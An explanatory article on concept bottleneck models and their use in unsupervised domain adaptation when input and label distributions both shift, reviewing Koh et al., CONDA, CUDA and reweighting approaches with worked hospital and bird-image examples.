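# Concept bottleneck models and adaptation when both inputs and labels change

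## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what can change between two populations?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first estimates properties people have names for, called concepts, and then uses only those estimates to predict a label. For example, it might estimate concepts such as the presence of a bone spur from an X-ray image, then use them to predict the severity of the patient's arthritis. The layer that holds the concepts is called the bottleneck because the input can affect the prediction only through that layer.

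Researchers first became interested in concept bottleneck models because they wanted to inspect and correct predictions. The models are now also used in domain adaptation, which adjusts a predictor fitted to one population for use on another. Standard methods require either the way labels depend on inputs or the way inputs depend on labels to be the same in both populations. Often both change, but since 2022 a few researchers have argued that recorded concepts can still make a correction possible.

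### How the model works

The idea of predicting labels through named attributes goes back to work in 2009 on recognising faces and animals, but neural networks that mapped images directly to labels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks. Each training example consists of an input x, a list of k concept values c, and a label y. A function g maps the input to k estimated concepts, a second function f maps those estimates to the label, and the prediction is f(g(x)). An ordinary network needs little change to take this form. The designer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a penalty that pulls each unit towards the annotated value of its concept. The annotations are necessary only during training. Afterwards, the model estimates the concepts itself.

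The paper uses two datasets. The first has 36,369 data points from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which compiles X-rays and clinical records of people at risk of knee osteoarthritis. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a four-level measure of severity. The ten concepts describe features that radiologists assess to determine the grade, such as narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and calcification. The second dataset has 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the bird annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues settled them by majority vote within each species. For example, if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as having black wings. All birds of a species therefore have the same concept values, whereas knees with the same grade can have different ones.

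There are three ways to train the two functions. Independent training fits f on the true concepts and g on the images, each without regard to the other. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on the estimates that g produces, so that f can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

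where L_Y measures the error on the label, L_C the error on each concept, and the number λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ shrinks towards zero the result approaches a standard network that ignores the concepts altogether.

| Training | Knee grade: root mean square error (scale 0 to 3) | Bird species: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
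| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck does not reduce accuracy on the knee task, where the sequential model matches the standard network using about a quarter of the training data. It does lower accuracy somewhat on the bird task, but joint training recovers most of the loss.

The bottleneck also lets a person correct the model's concept predictions. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that value, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the annotated values for the predicted ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, so this figure is an estimate of what a careful reader could achieve. When the experimenters replaced all ten values, the independent model improved the most, because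 its f had been trained on true concepts. A joint model with λ set very low got slightly worse when given the true values, because its units no longer represented the concepts they were named after.

Such a correction changes the model's estimate of a concept, not the patient's knee, so the concepts need not cause the label. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. A model can still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting a wrong estimate of swelling can still improve the prediction. They also found that bottleneck models made fewer errors than the standard network on birds pasted onto unfamiliar backgrounds, an early sign that the design might help when the data change.

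### Two hospitals, one set of labels

Suppose a team trains a predictor on labeled X-rays from patients at hospital P, and hospital Q wants to use it. Q has plenty of X-rays but no labels, perhaps because it cannot pay specialists to produce them, and its patients differ from those at P in age, income and state of health. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce its problem. P is the source population, with probabilities written p, and Q is the target population, with probabilities written q. The aim is to estimate q(y | x), the probability of each label y for a patient at Q with X-ray x. Researchers call this task unsupervised domain adaptation, where "unsupervised" means that the target data have no labels.

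The task is impossible without a further assumption. The joint distribution at Q factors as q(x, y) = q(x) q(y | x), and unlabelled X-rays from Q determine q(x) but don't restrict q(y | x). Two versions of Q could have identical X-rays even though a certain shadow always means disease in one and never does in the other. The team would have the same data in both cases, so any method would return the same predictor, which would be badly wrong in at least one of them. Labels from P help distinguish these cases only if the team assumes something about what P and Q have in common.

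Knowing that the same rule relates labels to inputs in both populations may not be enough for adaptation. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with evenly spaced points on a line, alternating between source and target. Every source point has label 0 and every target point has label 1. One fixed rule assigns all the labels, so the relation of label to input is the same in both populations. The two sets of points can be arbitrarily close together, and within either population a single cut-off classifies every point correctly. Yet the best cut-off for the source gets nearly every target point wrong. The example is artificial, since real images do not alternate in this way, but it shows that a shared rule helps only where it can be learned from source data for the inputs that matter in the target.

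### Covariate shift and label shift

Two assumptions dominate the field. Under covariate shift ("covariate" being the statistician's word for an input variable) the inputs change in frequency while the label keeps its relation to them:

$$q(x) \neq p(x), \qquad q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x).$$

Suppose Q serves an older town than P, so more of its X-rays show narrowed joints. If radiologists at both hospitals grade films by the same criteria, a given film still receives the same grade at either one. For such cases, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation. Editing could change a grade read off the film, but not the result of a biopsy. They add that the answer is not always clear, since a radiologist's report may also draw on blood tests or other findings not in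 the image.

Under label shift the labels change in frequency while each label keeps its typical inputs:

$$q(y) \neq p(y), \qquad q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y).$$

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia predictor that a clinic trains in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the predictor flags 5% of them. Pneumonia looks the same on a chest X-ray in both months, but more patients have it in January. A patient with a given cough or faint shadow is more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic, so p(y | x) has changed and covariate shift would be the wrong assumption.

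Either assumption makes a correction possible through importance weighting. The team cannot measure errors at Q, where it has no labels, but it can measure them at P and count each case there according to how much more common, or rarer, such cases are at Q. For a predictor h and a measure of error ℓ,

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q(X,Y)}{p(X,Y)}\;\ell(h(X),Y)\right].$$

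The fraction is the importance weight. The team cannot compute it directly because its numerator depends on the labels at Q, which are unknown. Under covariate shift, it reduces to q(x)/p(x), which the team can estimate from X-rays alone. Under label shift, it reduces to q(y)/p(y), the change in how common each diagnosis is. Lipton and colleagues estimate that ratio from the predictor's outputs at the two sites.

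Such weights can change a prediction a lot. If the true rate of pneumonia has gone from 0.1% to 5%, the weight for "pneumonia" is 50 and the weight for "no pneumonia" is about 0.95. If the August model gives a patient a 2% chance of pneumonia, the weighted values are 50 × 0.02 = 1 for "pneumonia" and 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93 for "no pneumonia". The adjusted chance of pneumonia is then 1 / (1 + 0.93), or about 52%.

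Weighting has limits even when its assumption holds. The source must contain every kind of case that occurs in the target, because weighting cannot add missing cases. If some of these cases are scarce in the source, a few patients receive very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) shows that, for a single input with a bell-shaped distribution in both populations, the variance of the weights is finite only if the source's standard deviation exceeds about 0.71 times the target's. Ben-David and colleagues construct pairs of problems that look identical in the training data, where weighting by inputs greatly improves the predictor in one and ruins it in the other.

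### When a third factor moves both

In covariate shift the change is in the inputs, and in label shift it is in the labels. Real patient populations can differ in both. A hospital in a poorer district sees people with different jobs, histories and access to care, and these affect both the X-ray and the outcome. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Castro and colleagues give the example of sunlight, which both damages skin cells and raises vitamin D, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other.

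An example with invented numbers shows the damage. The label is now whether a patient will need a knee replacement within five years, and the input is whether the X-ray shows a narrowed joint space. The third factor is occupation, which varies with income. Among 100 office workers, 20 have narrowed joints, and 10 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80 will need a replacement. Among 100 manual workers, 40 have narrowed joints, and 32 of those 40 and 24 of the other 60 will need one. These rates hold at both hospitals. The only difference between the hospitals is that 90% of P's patients are office workers and 90% of Q's are manual workers.

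| Chance of needing a replacement | Joint narrowed | Joint not narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| P's predictor, left alone as covariate shift would allow | 55% | 8% |
| P's predictor with exact label-shift weights | 86% | 29% |
| True rate at Q | 78% | 35% |

P's predictor greatly underestimates the risk that Q's patients will need a replacement. The label-shift correction overestimates this risk for patients with narrowed joints and underestimates it for the rest, even though it is given the exact number of people at Q who will need a replacement. It fails because the X-rays of replacement patients also differ between P and Q. 67% of these patients have narrowed joints at P, compared with 58% at Q. Both the chance of replacement given an X-ray and the distribution of X-rays given replacement status have therefore changed, although nothing about individual office workers or manual workers has changed.

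Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the general form of the first error. Writing u for the group,

$$p(y \mid x) - q(y \mid x) = \sum_u p(y \mid x, u)\,\big[p(u \mid x) - q(u \mid x)\big].$$

A predictor trained at P averages the right answers for each group, weighted by P's mix of groups. Among patients with narrowed joints, 18% are manual workers at P, compared with 95% at Q. The paper claims that the resulting error at Q is non-zero whenever there is a shift, which is slightly too strong. The error is zero if the relation between X-ray and outcome is the same in every group, or if the X-ray reveals the group, a possibility the paper's own simulations are designed to rule out. Otherwise, more data from P will not help, because the error comes from averaging with P's mix of groups, not from having too small a sample.

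Hospitals differ in several respects at once, so the assumption that only one thing changes describes them poorly. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* shows this with a model built at Duke that performed worse on patients from Emory University and from a third collection, iCAD. Emory's patients were younger than Duke's and more of them were Black; iCAD's were older. The share of malignant cases was 36 of 78 in the Duke test set, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in iCAD. The study names such differences as the likely cause of the losses but does not measure how much each contributed, so it cannot show that a common cause was involved.

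If the team had recorded each patient's group at P, it could reweight by q(u)/p(u), much as one reweights by the label under label shift. The problem is harder when the group proportions change and nobody has recorded the groups. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call this latent subgroup shift. Their solution uses concepts, but in a different role than in a trained network.

### Two meanings of "concept bottleneck"

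In Koh and colleagues' work, a concept bottleneck is a network architecture. The network is designed so that its prediction depends on the image only through the estimated concepts, regardless of how images, concepts and labels are related in the world.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, and Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, treat the bottleneck C as a variable recorded in the data, such as a physician's summary of where an infection has spread. They assume that within each group U, C carries all of the dependence between the input X and the label Y, so Y is independent of X given C and U. This doesn't require training a network through C. The assumption is about the patients and can be false, but researchers usually can't test it with the data because U is unrecorded.

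The two meanings are easy to confuse because the later papers reuse the earlier example. Tsai and colleagues reinterpret the knee data, treating the radiologists' features as C, demographic differences as U, and the patient's background and clinical history as a noisy indicator of U. Their interpretation requires the features to stand between image and outcome, which Koh and colleagues expressly did not require. In a trained network, an incomplete list of concepts lowers accuracy, and the designer can add a direct path from image to label to recover some of it. In Tsai and colleagues' setting, such a path violates the assumption that the correction depends on.

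In *How well do trained concept bottleneck models cope with new data?*, the phrase means the architecture. From *What if the group behind the change was never recorded?* onwards, it means the recorded variable, until *How good must the concepts be?*, which covers both together. "Concept shift" is also easy to misread. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, and many others use it to mean a change in p(y | x), not a concept such as bone spurs becoming more common.

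The architecture alone does not solve hospital Q's problem. The input in the knee-replacement example, a narrowed joint, is one of Koh and colleagues' concepts. Even a network that detected narrowed joints perfectly would estimate that Q's patients who have them have a 55% chance of needing a replacement, when the true figure is 78%. This is because the network learned its second step, from concept to label, from the mix of patients at P.

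## How well do trained concept bottleneck models cope with new data?

There was reason to expect a bottleneck to help with new data even without any correction for the change. If most training photographs of gulls show the sea, a standard network can learn to treat the sea as evidence of a gull, and may then fail to recognise a gull in a car park. In a bottleneck model, the sea can affect the prediction only through the estimates of concepts such as grey wings or a yellow beak. Many inland birds also have grey wings, so the sea is a weaker clue to wing colour than to species, and the network gains less from learning to use it.

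Koh and colleagues (2020) tested concept bottleneck models on photographs of birds against unfamiliar backgrounds, and concluded that models which have learned the right concepts can be more robust to covariate shifts such as a change of background. But they compared the models with a standard network on the same altered photographs, and a model can beat a standard network while still losing a lot of accuracy. In *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that concept bottleneck models identified about 80% of birds correctly when the test photographs resembled the training ones, but only about 66% when the backgrounds changed.

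The concept predictor g also learns from images, so it can learn to rely on the background, as a standard network does. If most birds with webbed feet appear on water, g may predict webbed feet wherever there is water. Checking the predicted concepts on held-out source images may not reveal this because, as Koh and colleagues point out, those images may contain the same misleading correlations, in which case a model that relies on them still scores well.

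### Changes in the image and changes in the concepts

Newer bottleneck models don't need every training image to be annotated, because they take their concepts from a foundation model, a large network pre-trained on broad data. One such network is CLIP, which places images and written descriptions in a shared space. In *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) examined how these bottleneck models behave on new data and proposed a way to adapt them. They published the work at a conference the following year as *CONDA*, short for "concept-based dynamic adaptation".

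The foundation model turns an image x into a long list of numbers φ(x). Each concept, such as "stripes", is a direction in that space, and the image's score for the concept measures how far φ(x) points in that direction. A single linear layer then converts the scores into a prediction:

$$f(x) = W\,C\,\phi(x) + b.$$

The rows of C are the concept vectors, and W holds the weight of each concept for each label. Choi and colleagues obtained C in three ways: from a ready-made bank of concepts, by searching for the vectors that gave the best accuracy, and from a list of concepts that the language model GPT-3 wrote for the task.

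New data can differ from the training data through low-level or concept-level shifts. A low-level shift, such as noise or blur, alters the pixels but should not change the distribution of concept scores. A concept-level shift is a change in concept prevalence, such as when the background behind birds changes from water to land. It alters the distribution of concept scores but should not change the distribution of predictions.

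These definitions compare overall proportions, so they can miss errors in individual predictions. In a collection with equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, where every bird's background matches its type, a model that uses only the background predicts half of each. If all the backgrounds are then swapped, it still predicts half of each, but every prediction is wrong. The definitions also exclude cases where the labels become more or less common. If disease is twice as common at a new hospital, a good model's predictions should change.

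### How much accuracy falls

Choi and colleagues used five pairs of datasets. For low-level shifts, they used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and tested on copies with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, fog and blur. For concept-level shifts, they used Waterbirds and MetaShift. In the Waterbirds source, every landbird appears against land and every waterbird against water, and the target swaps the backgrounds. In the MetaShift source, cats appear with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, while in the target both appear with shelves. The fifth dataset, Camelyon17, contains microscope slides of lymph nodes, which the model must classify as benign or cancerous. The source slides come from three hospitals and the target slides from another, and the hospitals differ in staining, equipment and imaging.

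The table gives the average accuracy across classes for the bottleneck with the ready-made concept bank. The linear probe is a control with one linear layer trained directly on φ(x), without the concepts.

| Data | Bottleneck, source | Bottleneck, target | Linear probe, source | Linear probe, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 82.6% | 93.3% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 51.5% | 66.7% | 55.3% |
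| Waterbirds | 97.8% | 32.0% | 97.4% | 54.1% |
| MetaShift | 97.9% | 84.5% | 97.3% | 80.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 89.1% | 89.7% | 92.1% | 93.7% |

Under corruption, the bottleneck loses slightly more accuracy than the control. On Waterbirds, its accuracy on the worst class, which the paper calls worst-group accuracy, falls from 96.3% to 27.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. On MetaShift it falls from 96.9% to 73.9%, but the bottleneck keeps more of its accuracy there than the linear probe does.

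The Waterbirds result seems to contradict the 2020 test because the two bottlenecks contained different concepts. Koh and colleagues' 112 attributes all describe birds. The Waterbirds bank consisted of concepts for nature, colour and texture, and when Choi and colleagues inspected a bottleneck built from it, they found no concepts related to birds. The model had learned to recognise waterbirds by water, which the bottleneck allowed because water was one of its concepts. Removing the misleading concepts would not have been enough to fix the model, since it had no bird concepts to use instead. The problem could not have been detected from the source data either, because "waterbirds have webbed feet" and "waterbirds are on water" both fit every source image.

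### Adjusting a bottleneck without labels

CONDA is for a user who has the trained model and unlabelled target images, but no access to the source data. The user still needs the mean and covariance of the source concept scores for each class.

Because the target data has no labels, CONDA first generates its own, called pseudo-labels. Two predictors built on the foundation model each predict a class, and CONDA uses the more confident prediction. One is the linear probe, and the other is a zero-shot predictor, which compares the image with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and needs no training on the task. CONDA then processes the target images in batches, making up to three adjustments to the model on each batch, predicting that batch's labels, and carrying the adjusted model over to the next.

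Concept-score alignment changes the concept vectors C. It is meant for low-level shifts, where, say, blurring lowers the "stripes" score of every zebra. For each class y the method treats the source scores as a bell-shaped cloud with mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures how far an image's scores v = Cφ(x) lie from the cloud:

$$D_y(x) = (v-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1}(v-\mu_y).$$

It then moves the concept vectors so that each image lies close to the cluster for its pseudo-label and far from the other clusters, with a penalty for moving away from the original vectors. This is right only if each class has the same mix of concepts in both populations. Choi and colleagues add that the classes should keep roughly the same proportions.

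To adapt the label predictor, the method keeps the concept vectors fixed and refits W and b so that the predictions agree with the pseudo-labels. A penalty keeps most weights near zero so that people can still read them. This step is for cases where the model scores the concepts correctly but a concept no longer indicates the same label, as with water in Waterbirds. The refit weights can capture the new relation between concepts and labels only if the pseudo-labels reflect it.

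The final adjustment adds a few new concept vectors, five in most of the experiments, to cover concepts missing from the original list. Penalties limit how much the new vectors duplicate the old ones or each other. The new vectors have no names, so a separate program matches each one to the caption that fits it best. On Waterbirds, three of the five matched "feathers", "wings" and "beak", which is encouraging because the original list lacked these concepts.

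How much each adjustment helps depends on the type of change. On the corrupted photographs and the hospital slides, concept-score alignment alone did better than all three adjustments together. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, it had little effect, and refitting the label predictor alone did about as well as all three or better. To choose the best combination, a user would have to know the type of change, which can be hard to tell without labels.

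### The gains follow the pseudo-labels

The next table gives accuracy on the target data before and after adaptation for each source of concepts, along with the accuracy of the two predictors that supply the pseudo-labels.

| Data | Ready-made bank | Vectors chosen for accuracy | GPT-3 list | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.6 → 84.4% | 89.8 → 85.1% | 81.2 → 84.6% | 66.7% | 84.1% |
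| CIFAR-100 | 51.5 → 53.9% | 72.3 → 70.8% | 52.2 → 54.8% | 51.9% | 55.3% |
| Waterbirds | 32.0 → 60.7% | 45.0 → 61.1% | 46.2 → 62.7% | 61.1% | 54.1% |
| MetaShift | 84.5 → 93.7% | 90.5 → 93.8% | 83.7 → 93.9% | 94.7% | 80.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 89.7 → 91.2% | 95.0 → 92.5% | 91.8 → 93.2% | 84.6% | 93.7% |

The abstract's claim of gains "up to 28%" refers to the rise of nearly 29 points on Waterbirds. Adaptation improved the model in twelve of the fifteen cases and made it worse in three. In fourteen cases, the adapted model finished within three points of the better of the two labelling predictors. Models that started below that level rose to it, and the three that got worse had started above it.

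So CONDA mostly teaches the bottleneck to imitate the foundation model. Choi and colleagues say they aim to match the accuracy of direct prediction while still explaining predictions in terms of concepts. Above all, the foundation model must therefore still recognise the labels in the target data, and the three adjustments can't ensure that. When the researchers added severe noise to the MetaShift images, zero-shot accuracy fell to 70.5%, and adapting both the concept vectors and the label predictor lowered the bottleneck's accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6% overall and from 85.0% to 39.8% on the worse class. For the main tests on corrupted photographs, they had chosen the second of five severity levels because the foundation model's labels were too inaccurate at the fifth.

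They also ran the method with the true target labels in place of pseudo-labels, which gave 95.4% on Waterbirds and 97.3% on CIFAR-100. These figures overstate what better labelling could achieve, because the method trains on each batch with its true labels before predicting it. This is also why the CIFAR-100 figure can be 31 points higher than the same bottleneck's accuracy on the source data.

Adaptation also changes the model's explanations. On Waterbirds, concepts related to land began to count in favour of "waterbird". Choi and colleagues present this as a success because waterbirds do stand on land in the target data. But the adapted model has replaced one coincidence with another, and to the extent that it relies on the new one, it would fail again if the backgrounds changed back.

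The slide test is the closest of these tests to the problem of hospital Q, though the change there was mild. The ready-made bank lost no accuracy at the new hospital, and the other two bottlenecks lost about two points each. The choice of foundation model made a bigger difference than adaptation did. These results used BiomedCLIP, which was trained on data from many areas of medicine. With MedCLIP, which was trained on chest X-rays, accuracy with the ready-made bank fell from 76.9% at the source hospitals to 67.4% at the new one, and adaptation recovered 0.2 points. The concepts in that bank were colours and textures, which staining can change, rather than the features a pathologist would name. Choi and colleagues describe differences in how staff at the hospitals prepare and photograph the tissue, so the experiment provides little evidence about a hospital whose patients differ.

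### Aligning the concepts of two populations

Xu and colleagues' method, CUDA ("concept-based unsupervised domain adaptation"), needs more data than CONDA but doesn't need a foundation model to supply labels. It trains a model on source images with labels and concepts, and on target images with neither, to predict both in the target domain.

CUDA doesn't reduce a concept to one number. It computes two lists of numbers from each image for every concept i, one for the concept's presence and one for its absence, and mixes them according to the estimated probability ĉ that the concept is present:

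$$v_i = \hat{c}_i\,v_i^{(+)} + (1-\hat{c}_i)\,v_i^{(-)}.$$

The model joins these lists into the concept embedding v and predicts the label from it. This design improves accuracy, but the embedding can also carry information beyond the named concepts, a problem called leakage (see *How good must the concepts be?*).

Training sets two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell from v whether an image came from the source or the target, while the encoder that produces v learns to make this difficult. If the encoder succeeds completely, target images have the same distribution of embeddings as source images. Xu and colleagues expect the label predictor and the concept estimator, which both learned from source annotations, to then work on the target too. This is how the model can estimate target concepts that nobody has annotated. The encoder and the predictor minimise

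$$\mathcal{L}_p + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_c - \lambda_d \min\{\mathcal{L}_d,\,\tau\},$$

where L_p is the error on source labels, L_c the error on source concepts, L_d the discriminator's error, and the two λs set the balance.

The cap τ allows for real differences in concepts between populations. Xu and colleagues give the example of birds that are mainly brown, which might make up 19% of the source and 17% of the target. Forcing these shares to be equal would make the model get this concept wrong for some birds. Once the discriminator's error reaches τ, raising it further no longer improves the encoder's objective. A discriminator that can only guess has an error of log 2, about 0.693, so a τ below that leaves some difference between the source and target.

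Xu and colleagues' formula implies that at the optimum the two distributions of embeddings differ by at most log 2 − τ, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and log 2 for ones that never overlap. They state that the difference is exactly log 2 − τ, but the capped term takes the same value for every smaller difference. In five of their nine tasks they set τ to 0.7, which is just above log 2 and so, by their theory, amounts to full alignment. The cap could still have some effect in practice, because an imperfectly trained discriminator's error can exceed log 2. Their evidence for tolerating a difference is a plot of two selected concepts, whose estimated distributions are closer to the true ones with the cap.

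### An error bound and what it leaves out

The method has a theoretical motivation. Extending a standard result in domain adaptation, Xu and colleagues show for two-class problems that the target error of a predictor h satisfies

$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S^{c}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S^c,T) + \eta^{c} + R\;\mathbb{E}_S\big[\lVert \hat{c}-c\rVert_2\big].$$

The first term on the right is the model's error on the source when it uses the true concepts. The distance d measures how easily the permitted predictors can separate source embeddings built on true concepts from target embeddings. The last term is the average error in the source concept estimates, multiplied by a constant R. CUDA's training tries to reduce all three terms, and its tolerance allows a slightly larger d to improve the concept estimates.

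The remaining term, η, is the smallest combined error that any single predictor could achieve on the two populations. It depends on the target labels, so the team cannot measure it or train the model to reduce it. Alignment can also increase it. For example, an encoder could make d very small by giving sick patients at Q the same embeddings as healthy patients at P, but then no predictor would work at both hospitals.

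A later theorem in the paper, which describes the best possible encoder, assumes that the label is independent of the population, so p(y) and q(y) must be equal. The aligned embeddings must also have the same relationship to the label in both populations. Otherwise, a predictor trained on the source will be wrong on the target, however well the embeddings match.

### How CUDA compares with ordinary adaptation

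Xu and colleagues tested nine tasks in three groups. The bird tasks swap the backgrounds and have either two classes or 200 species. The digit tasks move between collections of handwritten or photographed numerals, and their eleven concepts are shapes such as "ring" and "arc". In the skin-disease tasks, the source and target patients have different skin tones, on a scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and dermatologists chose the 48 concepts. The middle column below gives the best result on each task from five adaptation methods that don't use concepts.

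| Task | Plain bottleneck | Best ordinary method | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 2 classes | 74.8% | 56.0% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, 200 species | 63.9% | 79.9% | 75.9% |
| Original bird photographs → Waterbirds | 63.9% | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| MNIST → MNIST-M (digits) | 49.7% | 66.0% | 95.2% |
| SVHN → MNIST (digits) | 65.0% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| MNIST → USPS (digits) | 61.8% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| Skin tone I–II → III–IV | 72.4% | 76.3% | 78.9% |
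| Skin tone III–IV → V–VI | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.6% |
| Skin tone III–IV → I–II | 70.5% | 75.0% | 76.5% |

CUDA improves on the plain bottleneck in every task, but its results against the ordinary methods are more mixed. Two leads, of 37 and 29 points, account for most of its advantage in the paper's averages. Its other five leads are about 2.5 points or less. On both tasks with 200 species, GH++, which balances classification and alignment during training, beats it by four to five points.

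The comparison isn't quite even, because CUDA learns from concept annotations that the ordinary methods don't get. But the annotations can't be the whole explanation. When Xu and colleagues added concept prediction to an ordinary adaptation method, it got 66.8% on the two-class bird task, below even the plain bottleneck. More accurate concepts don't obviously explain the gain either. On that task, the plain bottleneck estimated 93.6% of concepts correctly and CUDA 94.6%, while label accuracy rose by 18 points. CUDA may have improved on the concepts that mattered most, or the gain may come from the rest of the embedding. CUDA also responded well to human correction, staying ahead of the other concept models at every proportion of estimated concepts that the researchers replaced with true ones.

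In the skin task, the plain bottleneck had the same accuracy in every run, to two decimal places, which would happen if it gave every image the most common label. If so, most of the 78.8% accuracy on the darkest skin reflects how common that label is, and CUDA's lead over always guessing it is under two percentage points. It would also mean that the most common label made up 70% of one group and 79% of another, a modest violation of the theorem's assumption that label proportions are equal. Concept accuracy is misleading for a similar reason. The two plain concept models got over 92% of concepts right in all three tasks, but their F1 scores, which penalise a model for missing rare concepts, were between 52% and 57%.

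Xu and colleagues also tested CONDA, whose accuracy was below 1% on both tasks with 200 species and about 10% on two of the digit tasks, no better than chance. Zero-shot prediction was close to useless on all of these tasks, which fits CONDA's dependence on pseudo-labels. That dependence doesn't explain the skin tasks, where zero-shot accuracy was about 70% and CONDA's was below 15%. These results come from one team testing a rival method, partly with a different foundation model, and probably understate what CONDA can do when carefully tuned.

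### When alignment removes a real difference

Xu and colleagues say the changes they tested mainly involve backgrounds and other factors unrelated to the label. Making two populations look alike is reasonable when they differ in such factors. That reasoning doesn't apply to the invented knee-replacement example, because the patients themselves differ between the two hospitals. At P, 22% of patients have narrowed joints and 18% will need a replacement, compared with 38% and 52% at Q.

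If an encoder makes the embeddings from the two hospitals identically distributed, any predictor that uses them must flag the same share of patients at both. If it flags the correct 18% at P, it also flags 18% at Q and misses at least 34 of every 100 patients there. Better X-rays or a better network wouldn't help, because the error follows from the alignment alone. The same problem affects the concepts. A model that estimates the same prevalence of narrowed joints at both hospitals, and is right at P, must misread at least 16 of every 100 X-rays at Q.

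CUDA's tolerance reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. For embeddings to predict every patient's outcome correctly at both hospitals, their distributions at the two hospitals must differ by at least 0.064 on the Jensen–Shannon scale. A τ of 0.6 allows a difference of 0.093, which is enough. But the tolerance limits only the size of the difference, so all of it could come from the hospitals' different scanners while the encoder still erases the difference in outcomes.

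CONDA aligns the scores within each class, so a change in class proportions does less direct damage. It still assumes that concepts stay equally common within each class, which is false under latent subgroup shift. In the example, 67% of replacement patients have narrowed joints at P and 58% at Q. Concept-score alignment would change the meaning of "narrowed joint" until the gap closed, as if the lower figure were a measurement error. Experiments on Waterbirds show this kind of harm. Source waterbirds score high on water and target waterbirds score high on land, so aligning the class pushes the water vector to respond to land. When Choi and colleagues applied this step with only a weak penalty on moving the vectors, accuracy on the worst class fell almost to zero.

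Refitting the label predictor looks like the better remedy for hospital Q, since the error lies in the step from concepts to label, but the pseudo-labels are again a problem. If they come from P's predictor, every patient with a narrowed joint gets the label "replacement", because 55% is above one half, and every other patient gets "no replacement". Fitting the model to those labels pushes its estimates towards 100% and 0%, when the true rates at Q are 78% and 35%. Accuracy, the main measure in both papers, would not change, because the most likely label for each X-ray stays the same, but a surgeon using the estimates to decide whether to operate would have the wrong risk.

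## How can a predictor be reweighted when the mix of cases changes?

Reweighting uses the difference in concept prevalence that alignment methods such as CUDA try to remove. If bone spurs are three times as common at hospital Q as at hospital P, an unclear mark on an X-ray from Q is more likely to be a spur than the same mark at P. A correction can raise the predicted probability of a spur accordingly, using the same algebra as for label shift but with the concept in place of the label.

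### When only concept prevalence changes

Suppose that there is no hidden group and that the two populations differ only in how common the concepts are:

$$q(c) \neq p(c), \qquad q(x \mid c) = p(x \mid c), \qquad q(y \mid c) = p(y \mid c).$$

Suppose also that the concepts carry all of the dependence between input and label, so that once a doctor knows the concepts, the X-ray itself adds nothing to the prediction. The prediction for a patient at Q is then an average over the possible concept values:

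$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\, q(c \mid x).$$

Only the second factor differs from P. By Bayes' rule, q(c | x) equals p(x | c) q(c) / q(x), and p(x | c) equals p(c | x) p(x) / p(c). Substituting one into the other gives

$$q(c \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\,\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \;\propto\; p(c \mid x)\,\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}.$$

The fraction p(x)/q(x) is the same for every concept value, so the team can ignore it and rescale the results to sum to one. Lemberger and Panico derive this formula for labels, and it works the same way for concepts.

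Suppose 20% of patients at P and 60% at Q have a bone spur. At both hospitals, arthritis is severe in 90% of patients with a spur and 10% of those without. For one blurred X-ray, the concept predictor trained at P gives a 40% chance of a spur, so P's model puts the chance of severe arthritis at 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. For Q, the weights are 0.6/0.2 = 3 for "spur" and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for "no spur". Multiplying 0.4 and 0.6 by these weights gives 1.2 and 0.3, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. The predicted chance of severe arthritis becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

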